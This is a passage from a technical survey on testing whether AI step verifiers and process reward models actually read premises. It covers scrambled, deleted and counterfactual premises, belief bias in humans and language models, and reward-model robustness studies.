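On the MNLI pairs that RoBERTa originally labelled correctly, it kept the right label for 70.7% of the scrambled versions on average. This is about twice the rate of guessing, and RoBERTa was usually confident. InferSent, an older model, kept the right label for 84.2%. RoBERTa also gave the original label to at least one scrambled version for 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, but this is weaker evidence because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly hit the right label at least once in 100 tries.

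Whether this is a fault depends on what a model ought to do with scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues describe three possible policies:

- A model could treat scrambled sentences as meaningless and always answer "neutral".
- It could try to understand them, fail, and give each label the same probability.
- It could ignore word order and give the same label as before.

The tested models came closest to ignoring word order, though none did so completely. People don't follow any of these policies exactly. Two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs, and one got 58% right and the other 38%. Sinha and colleagues had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so comparing its perfect score with the experts' scores overstates its advantage. The better expert's score suggests that a reader can sometimes recover the meaning.

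The correct score for a shuffled premise is harder to determine when the premise is short. Most readers can restore "metal of made armor is", and a verifier that does so may reasonably leave its score unchanged. "Electricity conducts metal" contains the same words as "metal conducts electricity" but is a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. A long premise in random order may convey nothing. The same scrambling program can produce all these outcomes, so no single score is right for every shuffled premise.

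In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues deleted whole classes of words from both sentences but, unlike in scrambling, left the remaining words in order. BERT got 83.7% of MNLI right with the text intact, 69.8% without nouns and 74.0% without verbs, but only 52.9% when nouns and verbs were all that remained. Talman and colleagues argue that sentences without nouns make so little sense that BERT must have used other clues. They also cite earlier work in which scrambling the words had little effect on the performance of models like BERT, because the individual words still revealed the answer.

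Both experiments alter the conclusion as well as the premise, which suits a test of a dataset but not a premise-ablation test.

Developers can train a model to treat scrambled text in a chosen way. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs for which the model still labeled at least one scrambled version correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal text did not fall. The new figure is about what a model would get by giving every scrambled pair the same label. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) instead adds an "invalid input" label and trains models to use it for scrambled text. The extra label suits a step verifier better, because with only two verdicts, maximum uncertainty means a score of 0.5, which is where many verifiers set their threshold.

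A more useful test of word order rearranges a premise into another clear sentence. The Djokovic step, which concludes that he is a professional tennis player because he is an athlete, is invalid when its general premise is "all professional tennis players are athletes". If the tester rearranges this premise to read "all athletes are professional tennis players", the conclusion follows. The new premise is false, but the step is now valid, so its score should rise. A verifier will score both versions alike if it ignores word order or relies only on stored facts about Djokovic.

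## Counterfactual premises

A counterfactual premise is one whose meaning the tester has changed so that different conclusions follow from it. For example, changing the Djokovic premise to the false claim that all athletes are professional tennis players made an invalid step valid without changing its conclusion. Such edits can add or remove support for a conclusion, so they can test whether a verifier accepts steps that become valid and rejects steps that become invalid.

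### Edits in two directions

In the first direction, the tester starts from a valid step with a believable conclusion and changes a premise so that the conclusion no longer follows. For example, "armor conducts electricity" loses its support when "metal conducts electricity" is changed to "metal conducts heat", so the verifier's score should fall.

In the second direction, the tester starts from an invalid step with an unbelievable conclusion. For example, "armor conducts water" does not follow from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity". If the tester changes the second premise to "metal conducts water", the conclusion does follow, and the verifier's score should rise. In a mathematics problem, changing a number can make a valid step invalid or an invalid step valid.

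The verifier's score may fall because the premises no longer support the conclusion, but it may also fall because the premise field is empty, the topic has changed, or the premises and conclusion share fewer words. Deleting premises can only remove support, so it always leaves some of these explanations open.

A rise in the score is harder to explain unless the verifier reads the premises. "Armor conducts water" is as implausible after the edit as before, so a verifier that scored only the conclusion would not raise its score. A verifier that penalizes anything odd would not raise it either, because the new premise is false. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa model also did worst on edits in this direction.

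A verifier could still use shared words as a shortcut, because "metal conducts water" shares two words with the conclusion, while the premise it replaced shared one. A control for this pairs "armor is made of wood" with "metal conducts water". Together these premises contain every word of the conclusion but do not entail it, so a verifier that reads them should still reject the step.

Retained acceptance doesn't apply in the second direction, because the verifier should have rejected the original steps. The tester can instead report the share of rejected steps that the verifier accepts after the edit. The score gap should be negative. If the score rises from 0.03 to 0.90, the gap is −0.87. Both directions are necessary because a verifier that accepts every step leaves no rejected steps to test in the second direction, so the tester can detect its fault only in the first.

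A verifier may also fail to raise its score because it judges soundness instead of validity. For example, it may read the premises but reject the new step because metal doesn't conduct water. Another of Clark and colleagues' variants distinguishes this fault from judging the conclusion's plausibility: armor is made of wood, wood conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity. The step is valid and the conclusion is true, but both premises are false. A verifier that judges soundness will reject the step, while one that judges the conclusion's plausibility will accept it.

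### BaRDa's four kinds of step

The armor steps come from BaRDa, a dataset that applies this idea across its 3,000 steps, 1,787 valid and 1,213 invalid. The steps fall into four groups, depending on whether the step is valid and whether all its statements are true.

Clark and colleagues measured how often four GPT models correctly judged whether an inference was valid. On valid inferences, GPT-4 was right 92.1% of the time when every statement was true and 75.2% when at least one was false. On invalid inferences, it was right 42.1% of the time when every statement was true and 90.0% when at least one was false.

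Acceptance rates make these results easier to compare. For valid steps, the acceptance rate is the same as the accuracy. For invalid steps, it is 100% minus the accuracy, so GPT-4 accepted 57.9% of invalid steps whose statements were all true and 10.0% of those with a false statement. The effect of validity is then the average acceptance rate for valid steps minus the average for invalid ones:

$$\frac{92.1 + 75.2}{2} - \frac{57.9 + 10.0}{2} \approx 50 \text{ points}$$

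The effect of truth compares steps whose statements are all true with the rest:

$$\frac{92.1 + 57.9}{2} - \frac{75.2 + 10.0}{2} \approx 32 \text{ points}$$

An ideal verifier would have a validity effect of 100 and a truth effect of 0. The table gives the acceptance rates and both effects for all four models.

| Model | Valid, all true | Valid, something false | Invalid, all true | Invalid, something false | Effect of validity | Effect of truth |
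|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 96.3% | 96.2% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 93.6% | 83.4% | 66.0% | 19.0% | 46 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 58.1% | 68.9% | 15.5% | 32 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 92.1% | 75.2% | 57.9% | 10.0% | 50 | 32 |

Curie, the smallest model, has by far the lowest truth effect, but only because it accepted nearly everything. For example, it accepted a step inferring that galaxies have stars from the fact that both are celestial bodies. A low truth effect is a good sign only when the validity effect is high.

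GPT-3.5 accepted invalid steps made of true statements more often than valid steps containing a false one, so truth mattered more than validity. GPT-4 did better, but it still accepted more than half of the invalid steps whose statements were all true, which are the ones most likely to cause errors in a search or a training run. The truth of the statements made a difference of 48 points on invalid steps and 17 on valid ones.

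The 32 points don't isolate the effect of a believable conclusion, because BaRDa counts a step as containing false facts if either a premise or the conclusion is false. About 1,000 of the steps are proofs that Entailer wrote for wrong exam answers, so their conclusions are false. GPT-3 wrote another 1,500 to support science facts that the researchers took to be true, and the remaining 500 come from EntailmentBank. This suggests that of the 1,281 steps that contain something false, roughly 1,000 have a false conclusion, and the other 280 or so have a false premise but a true conclusion.

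This mixture could bias the estimate in either direction. If false premises had no influence of their own, the 280 steps with true conclusions would dilute the effect of plausibility. If GPT-4 rejected steps because their premises were false, part of the 32 points would come from judging soundness. The groups also differ in who wrote the steps, so GPT-4 may have responded to differences in style.

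BaRDa also compares averages over different steps, not each step with an edited version of itself.

### Belief bias in people

Psychologists had a cleaner design forty years earlier. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with syllogisms, arguments in which two premises relate three categories. They used the same few terms to make both believable and unbelievable conclusions:

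| Premises | "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" (believable) | "Some cigarettes are not addictive" (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Follows | Does not follow |
| No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Does not follow | Follows |

In each column, the premises change and the conclusion stays the same. The two sets of premises contain the same words and each supports a different conclusion, so neither shared words nor the truth of the premises can explain the overall preference for one conclusion. BaRDa is not balanced in this way.

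In two of the three experiments, the students read the premises inside a short newspaper-style passage. In the other, one group of 16 saw the premises alone and gave much the same answers. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
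| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. When calculated the same way as for BaRDa, the effect of belief was 65, 39 and 50 points in the three experiments, and the effect of validity was 19, 35 and 36. Belief had the larger effect even in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that people should answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the information given.

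People were more biased on invalid arguments than on valid ones, as GPT-4 was on BaRDa. Evans and colleagues offer three explanations:

- People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree.
- They may always check both, but feel free to follow their beliefs when the premises leave a conclusion open without contradicting it.
- The believable conclusions may simply have had a stronger pull. Other students rated them close to the top of a seven-point scale for believability, but rated the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

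The first two would call for different repairs in a verifier, but the acceptance rates alone can't distinguish them. A verifier that never checks the premises behind a believable conclusion needs to be made to check them, while one that checks them but accepts any conclusion they don't contradict needs a stricter standard.

When people explained their decisions without mentioning the premises, their answers showed almost pure belief bias, with little effect of validity, which mattered much more when they did mention the premises. But an explanation given afterwards may be a rationalisation, and Evans and colleagues left open how far the explanations reflected people's reasoning. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that a language model writes before its verdict.

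Researchers often call belief bias in language models a content effect. It overlaps heavily with the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues measured. They sorted conclusions by whether the model itself classified them as true, while most studies of belief bias sort them by whether they are actually true.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half have false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". They define the content effect as

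$$CE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(A_{v,p} - A_{v,i}\right) + \left(A_{n,i} - A_{n,p}\right)\right]$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $v$ and $n$ stand for valid and not valid, and $p$ and $i$ for plausible and implausible conclusions. Rewritten as acceptance rates, this is the same calculation as the truth effect for BaRDa, so GPT-4's 32 points correspond to a content effect of 0.32.

The table shows the acceptance rates for two open models. Each model gave its verdict either immediately (direct) or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting).

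| Model and prompt | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 100% | 60.9% | 32.5% | 2.0% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 98.7% | 93.1% | 13.4% | 0% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 97.3% | 60.9% | 9.2% | 2.9% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 95.3% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.014 |

Qwen3-14B's direct verdicts reverse the human pattern. The model rarely accepted invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible ones. As a step verifier, it would seldom accept an invalid step but would reject many valid steps with surprising conclusions. A single content-effect score does not show this difference between the two error rates.

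To look inside the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text. They took the activations just before the model gave its verdict and averaged them separately for the arguments it called valid and those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages is a direction that stands for validity in that layer:

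$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using a separate task in which the model judged whether the conclusions alone were true or false. Its cosine similarity with the validity direction was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity between validity and two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another, was between −0.17 and 0.13. The overlap between validity and plausibility was therefore not just a by-product of asking yes-or-no questions.

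To test whether plausibility influences the verdict, which similar directions alone don't prove, Bertolazzi and colleagues shifted the models' activations. In some late layers, shifting them along the plausibility direction reversed a large share of the models' verdicts on validity. Shifting them along the validity direction also reversed verdicts on whether statements were true. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity between the two directions went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect.

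Another intervention shifted the activations away from those typical of judging truth and towards those typical of judging validity. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy at about 82%. The result comes from the layer where the shift worked best, so it may somewhat overstate the effect, but it suggests that the model has information about validity that plausibility interferes with.

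Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from pretraining text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises. A model that rarely sees a valid argument for a false conclusion gets little training signal to distinguish validity from truth. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with Entailer's training data, in which almost no invalid step had a true conclusion. Training on counterfactual examples would fill such gaps.

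Written reasoning significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models tested, but the directions for validity and plausibility remained about as similar as they were without it. Reasoning seems to keep this overlap from deciding the verdict without removing the overlap. A verifier that performs well when it can reason in writing first may therefore become biased again when a developer asks for an immediate score.

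### Whether extended reasoning removes the bias

Small models benefit unevenly from written reasoning. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One invalid syllogism in their paper concludes that roses are flowers, because all flowers need water and roses need water. One valid syllogism concludes that dolphins live in the desert, because they have fins and all things with fins live there.

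Maraia and colleagues score models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief bias, which is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. With written reasoning, the average score rose from 58.1 to 72.0 out of 100. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 50.8 to 81.7, but Mistral-7B only from 30.2 to 34.3. The dataset is balanced, so a verifier that accepted every argument would score 50, which is higher than Mistral-7B's score even with reasoning. They suggest that written reasoning often repeats the belief that would have decided a direct answer.

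*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) also found that the bias persisted under step-by-step prompting. The paper tested 11 models on six datasets, including its own CounterLogic, which has 1,800 problems and controls separately for validity and for whether the conclusion is true. The prompts told the models to rely only on the premises, but average accuracy was 72% when the problem agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

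The difference varied with the form of the argument. On CounterLogic, it was small for simple arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B", but exceeded 30 points for some forms with negation, such as "A or B; not A; so B". The difference was no larger for longer chains of reasoning. Most steps in EntailmentBank resemble the simple forms, so these averages may overstate the problem for a verifier of science explanations. When Joishy and colleagues had the models first classify the conclusion as believable or not, the average difference fell from 14 points to 7.

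More recent models do much better. *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, by Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), contains 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that are valid but have unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, accepted 98.8% of them at medium reasoning effort, but only 69.2% at the minimum setting. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7%, compared with 79.5% for the older GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B accepted more than 99% with or without extended reasoning, so extended reasoning before the verdict is not always necessary.

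These figures have a serious weakness as a test of a verifier, because the right answer in BIS is always yes. A verifier that accepts everything would score 100%. GPT-5-nano's improvement could come from less belief bias or from a greater tendency to answer yes. Nguyen and colleagues' dataset covers only one of the two directions, so a tester would have to add invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

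In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on valid and invalid syllogisms. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by replacing the terms with nonsense words, reversing the premises, or doing both. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference ranged from +46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B to −13.7 for Gemma 3 27B.

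Much of this spread comes from how readily each model accepts arguments in general. Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" syllogisms are invalid while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A model that rejected every syllogism without reading the conclusion would get 78% of the agreeing group and 26% of the conflicting group right, which would appear as a belief bias of 52 points.

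Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its low acceptance rate alone would produce about 43 points of its 47-point difference. The same calculation accounts for the entire 28-point difference for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which would otherwise be strong evidence that a reasoning model can be heavily biased. For Gemma 3 27B, which accepted most arguments, the calculation gives a difference of about −25 points, so the actual difference of −13.7 suggests some ordinary belief bias. The content effect avoids this problem by averaging the four groups with equal weight.

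The results for the best models are more reliable, because these models made too few errors for the imbalance to matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each got at least 97% right in both groups, with a difference of under 2 points between the groups. Stronger models are now available, so a current frontier model that reasons before answering probably shows little belief bias on ordinary syllogisms.

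Poddar and colleagues also found no significant benefit from telling models to think step by step. But their prompt still required a one-word answer, so many models may have had no chance to write out their reasoning. The result doesn't contradict the large improvements that Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

Syllogisms may also overstate the ability of models that reason at length, because these arguments have a strict form that a model can recognise and check. The steps given to a verifier are less strict in form, and their validity depends on what a reasonable person would conclude. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 200 short arguments, including some where ordinary readers' judgments differ from textbook logic.

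One of their arguments starts from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid in classical logic, where any "if" statement with a false condition is true, but most people would reject it. The four reasoning models agreed with most people on such arguments close to 0% of the time. Other arguments sound fine to most people but aren't valid in standard formal systems, such as "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake."

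Reasoning models did almost perfectly where logic and everyday judgment agreed, and much worse where they differed. Some models without extended reasoning training, prompted to reason step by step, came closer to everyday judgment. Telling the reasoning models to rely on common sense and relevance only partly changed their answers.

This matters for a step verifier because it has to apply the everyday definition of entailment. Extended reasoning may make a verifier less likely to accept a believable conclusion on bad grounds, but it may also make the verifier accept inferences that no ordinary reader would. The blue-car argument is especially awkward because its premise has nothing to do with the car. A tester who measures belief bias only on syllogisms would miss this side effect.

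### Judging an argument and revising an answer

Some studies of "confirmation bias" resemble tests of validity but measure belief updating. In these studies, the model gives an answer, receives new information and has to decide whether to change that answer. In a test of validity, it sees the premises and the conclusion together and judges the step once.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations of this second kind. Each begins with general rules that allow exceptions and asks whether a hypothesis holds. New facts then arrive one at a time, and the model answers again after each. The content is almost entirely about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so the model has no stored facts about them. The bias gap is the model's accuracy on facts that support its current answer of "yes" minus its accuracy on facts that defeat that answer.

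On reasoning from rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.935. When a new fact defeated a conclusion it had accepted, it changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.670 without extended reasoning and 0.008 with it. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, still had a gap of 0.67, although it was almost perfect on the unbelievable syllogisms of BIS. It labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis itself only 20.3% of the time.

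In these failures, the models held on to answers they had given earlier in the conversation. The usual belief bias can't explain this, because a conclusion about invented things is neither plausible nor implausible. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) offers another reason to separate the two kinds of test. In its task, models had to discover a hidden rule over several turns. Extended reasoning made them more successful, but not by reducing confirmation bias.

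In a premise-ablation test, a verifier that scores the original step and then the edited one in the same conversation may repeat its first verdict and so appear to ignore the premises. Scoring each version in a fresh conversation prevents this.

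## Comparing the tests on reward models

Most of the experiments so far made one kind of change to one group of models, so a difference between two results could come from the test or the model. Reward models for mathematics allow a better comparison, because researchers have tested the same models with deleted, swapped and edited premises. In these tests, the question supplies the premises and the worked solution serves as the conclusion.

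Tests on reward models are only loosely comparable to tests of an entailment step verifier. An entailment step has one conclusion, but a solution has many steps, and a process reward model scores each step given the question and all the earlier steps. Changing the question therefore changes only part of what a later step depends on.

### Three changes to the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four open scorers. Two are process reward models from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, are a process reward model and an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution. The problems came from five collections, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench).

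An example from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, shows what the changes look like. Jeff's work is 3 miles away, he walks there and back 5 times a week, and the question is how many miles he walks. The solution begins by adding 3 miles there and 3 miles back to get 6 miles a day. The solution stays the same while the tester alters the question in one of three ways:

- Deletion removes the question entirely.
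- A swap, which both papers call question shuffling, puts an unrelated question in its place, here one about the lengths of a red rope and a blue rope.
- A counterfactual edit changes the numbers, so that Jeff's work is 8 miles away and he walks there and back 7 times a week.

To compare the three, Xu and colleagues had a small Qwen model write 32 solutions to each question. The 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model then scored each solution twice, once with the original question and once with the altered input. They used the score of the last step as the score of the solution and measured the absolute difference $|r - r^*|$ between the two scores.

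On all four datasets in this comparison, deleting the question changed the scores least, swapping it changed them more, and altering its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues present these results as density plots for a single scorer and give no averages, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

They also tested a practical use of the scores, best-of-N selection, in which a scorer rates several solutions to the same question and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. The table shows average accuracy on four datasets. The Skywork scorers chose among 16 solutions and the Llama scorers among 8, written by a weaker model.

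| Scorer | No selection | Original question | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome model | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 66.1%. Selection had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so this was about a fifth of the benefit. Across the four scorers, selection without the question kept between 71% and 93% of the benefit. With a swapped question, the smallest scorer kept about half and the others kept little or none. In that test, both Llama scorers chose worse solutions than the solver produced without selection.

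Best-of-N selection is a lenient test because it only compares candidates that answer the same question. If deleting the question lowered every score by 0.5, the same solution would still rank first. A scorer can also find the best of 16 solutions by spotting arithmetic errors, which doesn't require the question. A verifier that accepts or rejects a single step has no other candidates to compare it with, so a 0.5 drop in score could change its decision.

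### Whether the scorers ignore the question

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on coherence, and that people overstate how much understanding of the problem contributes to the score. The first claim is plausible. But a scorer that ignored the question would have given the same scores under all three changes, and changing a few numbers in the question moved the scores a lot. The scorer evidently uses the question when there is one, at least to compare its numbers with those in the solution.

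A simpler explanation for the small effect of deletion is that solutions tend to repeat the question. The first line about Jeff already contains the distance and the return trip, and a later line has to mention the five days. Anyone who saw only the solution could reconstruct most of the problem.

A high score may even be correct when the question is missing. Xu and colleagues define the ideal score as the probability that the solution is correct, given the question. Without the question, the best estimate averages that probability over the questions the solution might answer. Very few questions fit a solution about a 3-mile walk to work, so a perfect scorer would give nearly the same score with or without the question.

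Deleting the premises of the armor step is a much harsher test, because "armor conducts electricity" doesn't repeat either of them.

Another result from Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they kept the question but removed the first half of each solution, accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer fell to 65.5%, a larger drop than from removing the question. Solutions usually restate the problem in their opening lines, but those lines also contain calculations, so the result is only suggestive. Deleting the question and every restatement of it would settle whether the explanation is right. If the scores were still high, they would reflect how plausible the remaining calculations looked.

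The absolute difference doesn't show whether a score rose or fell. The 32 solutions also include wrong ones. A wrong solution that scores 0.05 with its own question can barely fall when the question changes, so it adds a small difference even if the scorer is working properly. This may be why the changed numbers had the largest effect on GSM8K. Its problems are the easiest, so more of its solutions were right and probably started with high scores. A premise-ablation test avoids the problem by starting from valid steps that the verifier accepts.

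### An experiment that removed steps

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied whether language models reason less carefully when they can run Python code. Part of its evidence came from a Qwen process reward model, which scored solutions that seven models had written with and without the code tool. This comparison resembles a deletion test, but it measures how the tool affects the models' reasoning.

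To test whether this comparison was stable, they took problems for which the scorer had accepted both solutions, randomly removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps from each solution, and scored the solutions again. The averages were 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81.

These figures give the share of problems on which the scorer reached the same verdict for both shortened solutions. Two rejections count as agreement, so a scorer that rejected every shortened solution would get 1.00. Agreement of 81% after removing a fifth of the steps therefore does not mean that the scorer still accepted 81% of the shortened solutions.

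The figures do put limits on retained acceptance. Let $a$ be the share of problems with matching verdicts. On the remaining $1 - a$, the scorer accepted one solution and rejected the other. On the matching ones, it may have accepted both every time or rejected both every time. Retained acceptance $R$ must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1 - a}{2} \le R \le \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

With 20% of the steps removed, $a$ is 0.81 and $R$ lies between 9.5% and 90.5%. With 5% removed, $R$ lies between 5.5% and 94.5%. The true values are probably near the top of these ranges, because the scorer had accepted all of these solutions and removing one step in twenty is unlikely to have reversed nearly every verdict, but this is a guess about the scorer. Agreement also doesn't always fall as more steps are removed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 0.78 with 5% removed to 0.81 with 20% removed.

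Even an exact figure would include some correct verdicts among the faults, because a long solution can often do without some of its parts, just as a step can do without redundant premises.

### Repeats on other scorers

Tiwari and colleagues tested the larger Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the same three changes to the question. They report the direction and size of each change in score and include harmless rewording as a control. The table gives the average change in score.

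| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, same meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Changing the numbers again had the largest effect. For Qwen, the three changes rank in the same order that Xu and colleagues found, while for Skywork, deletion and swap had equal effects.

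The swap figures in the table are doubtful, however, because the paper's text contradicts them. According to the text, Skywork's scores cluster around a fall of 0.8 and Qwen's barely move. But with an average change of −0.20 and the reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of Skywork's scores can have fallen that far. Both the text and the table show that Qwen gives much lower scores when the numbers change.

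The two columns aren't directly comparable either. The Skywork test used the last step's score as the solution's score, while the Qwen test used the lowest step score. A single step that clashes with the new numbers is enough to give a solution a low score under Qwen's rule, so some of the difference between −0.85 and −0.45 may come from the scoring rule.

Harmless changes can also move scores, and some scorers are less steady under rewording than these two. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, using changes that leave a solution as correct as before. Inserting steps that only restate or recheck earlier ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth on 47.6% of the solutions. Reordering steps without breaking any dependency raised the score of an older model, Math-Shepherd, by that much on 32.8%. It also reduced the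 correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.152, from an already low 0.381.

Averaging the step scores can produce part of this effect. Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.6, and the solver adds two restatements that score 0.9 each. The average rises to 0.7 although the argument hasn't improved.

Length may also affect scores. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or rewriting them more wordily, and found that process reward models scored the longer versions higher. Tiwari and colleagues saw almost no such effect in their two scorers, so a tester has to check each scorer separately. If a verifier favors length, cutting even useless words could lower the step's score. As with reordered premises, a tester can use these harmless changes to estimate how much noise to allow for in a score gap.

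People still use these older scorers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (November 2026) uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its main step verifier. The paper mentions that steps which only restate the problem can get high scores while contributing nothing to a solution. Those scores are reasonable as a measure of validity, since a restatement does follow from the question, but they are a problem for anyone who treats them as a measure of progress.

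### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The scorers above output a number directly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes these from generative process reward models, which write a critique of the step and then score the step based on it. Written reasoning reduced the content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogism experiments, so it might help here too. The closest evidence comes from studies that altered the solution but not the question.

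Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built logical arguments with a symbolic prover and corrupted one step in each. In most cases, they had the prover confirm that the corrupted step could not be derived from what came before. They then recomputed the later steps from the corrupted one to keep the rest of the argument coherent, so a judge that only checked for smooth continuation would have trouble finding the error.

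Prompted models were tested on 100 arguments of 7 to 10 steps. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly as valid or invalid, but found the first unsupported step in only 57.5% of the arguments. On the same two measures, Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%, and the older GPT-4o scored 47.9% and 16.0%.

Chi and Wang take the difference between the two measures as a sign that finding the first error is a separate skill, but much of the difference may arise because a model has to judge several steps in a row correctly. To find an error at the fourth step, for example, it has to judge all four steps correctly. If GPT-5 is right on 86.6% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it will find the error in 56% of cases, which is close to its actual result. The same calculation for Gemini gives 78%, slightly below what it achieved. GPT-5 still misjudged more than one step in eight on arguments where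 a prover had settled the answer.

Verifiers can also accept solutions with missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a cheaper model than GPT-5.4 to check whether a solution's reasoning justified its answer, and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The researchers inspected the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed, and sided with GPT-5.4 on 13. In 10 of those, the cheaper model had accepted a solution that left out an important step. This shows that a stronger model can notice gaps that a weaker one misses, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the 17 are only the disagreements from a larger sample and would not include an omission that both models missed.

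### Five kinds of verifier

The pattern of results across several changes is more informative than any one of them. The table shows what five simplified verifiers would do with the armor step, which all of them accept in its original form. There are two kinds of counterfactual edit, because an edited premise can contradict the conclusion or merely stop supporting it:

- The contradicting edit replaces "metal conducts electricity" with "metal does not conduct electricity".
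- The unsupporting edit replaces "armor is made of metal" with "some armor is made of leather".

| The verifier | All premises deleted | Random swap | Contradicting edit | Unsupporting edit | Closest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the premises | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Gemini 2.5 Pro on syllogisms |
| Scores plausibility | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | GPT-3.5 on Levy/Holt, in part |
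| Matches words or topic | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | RoBERTa trained on mismatched EntailmentBank pairs |
| Accepts unless it sees a contradiction | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Accepts everything | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | GPT-3 curie on BaRDa |

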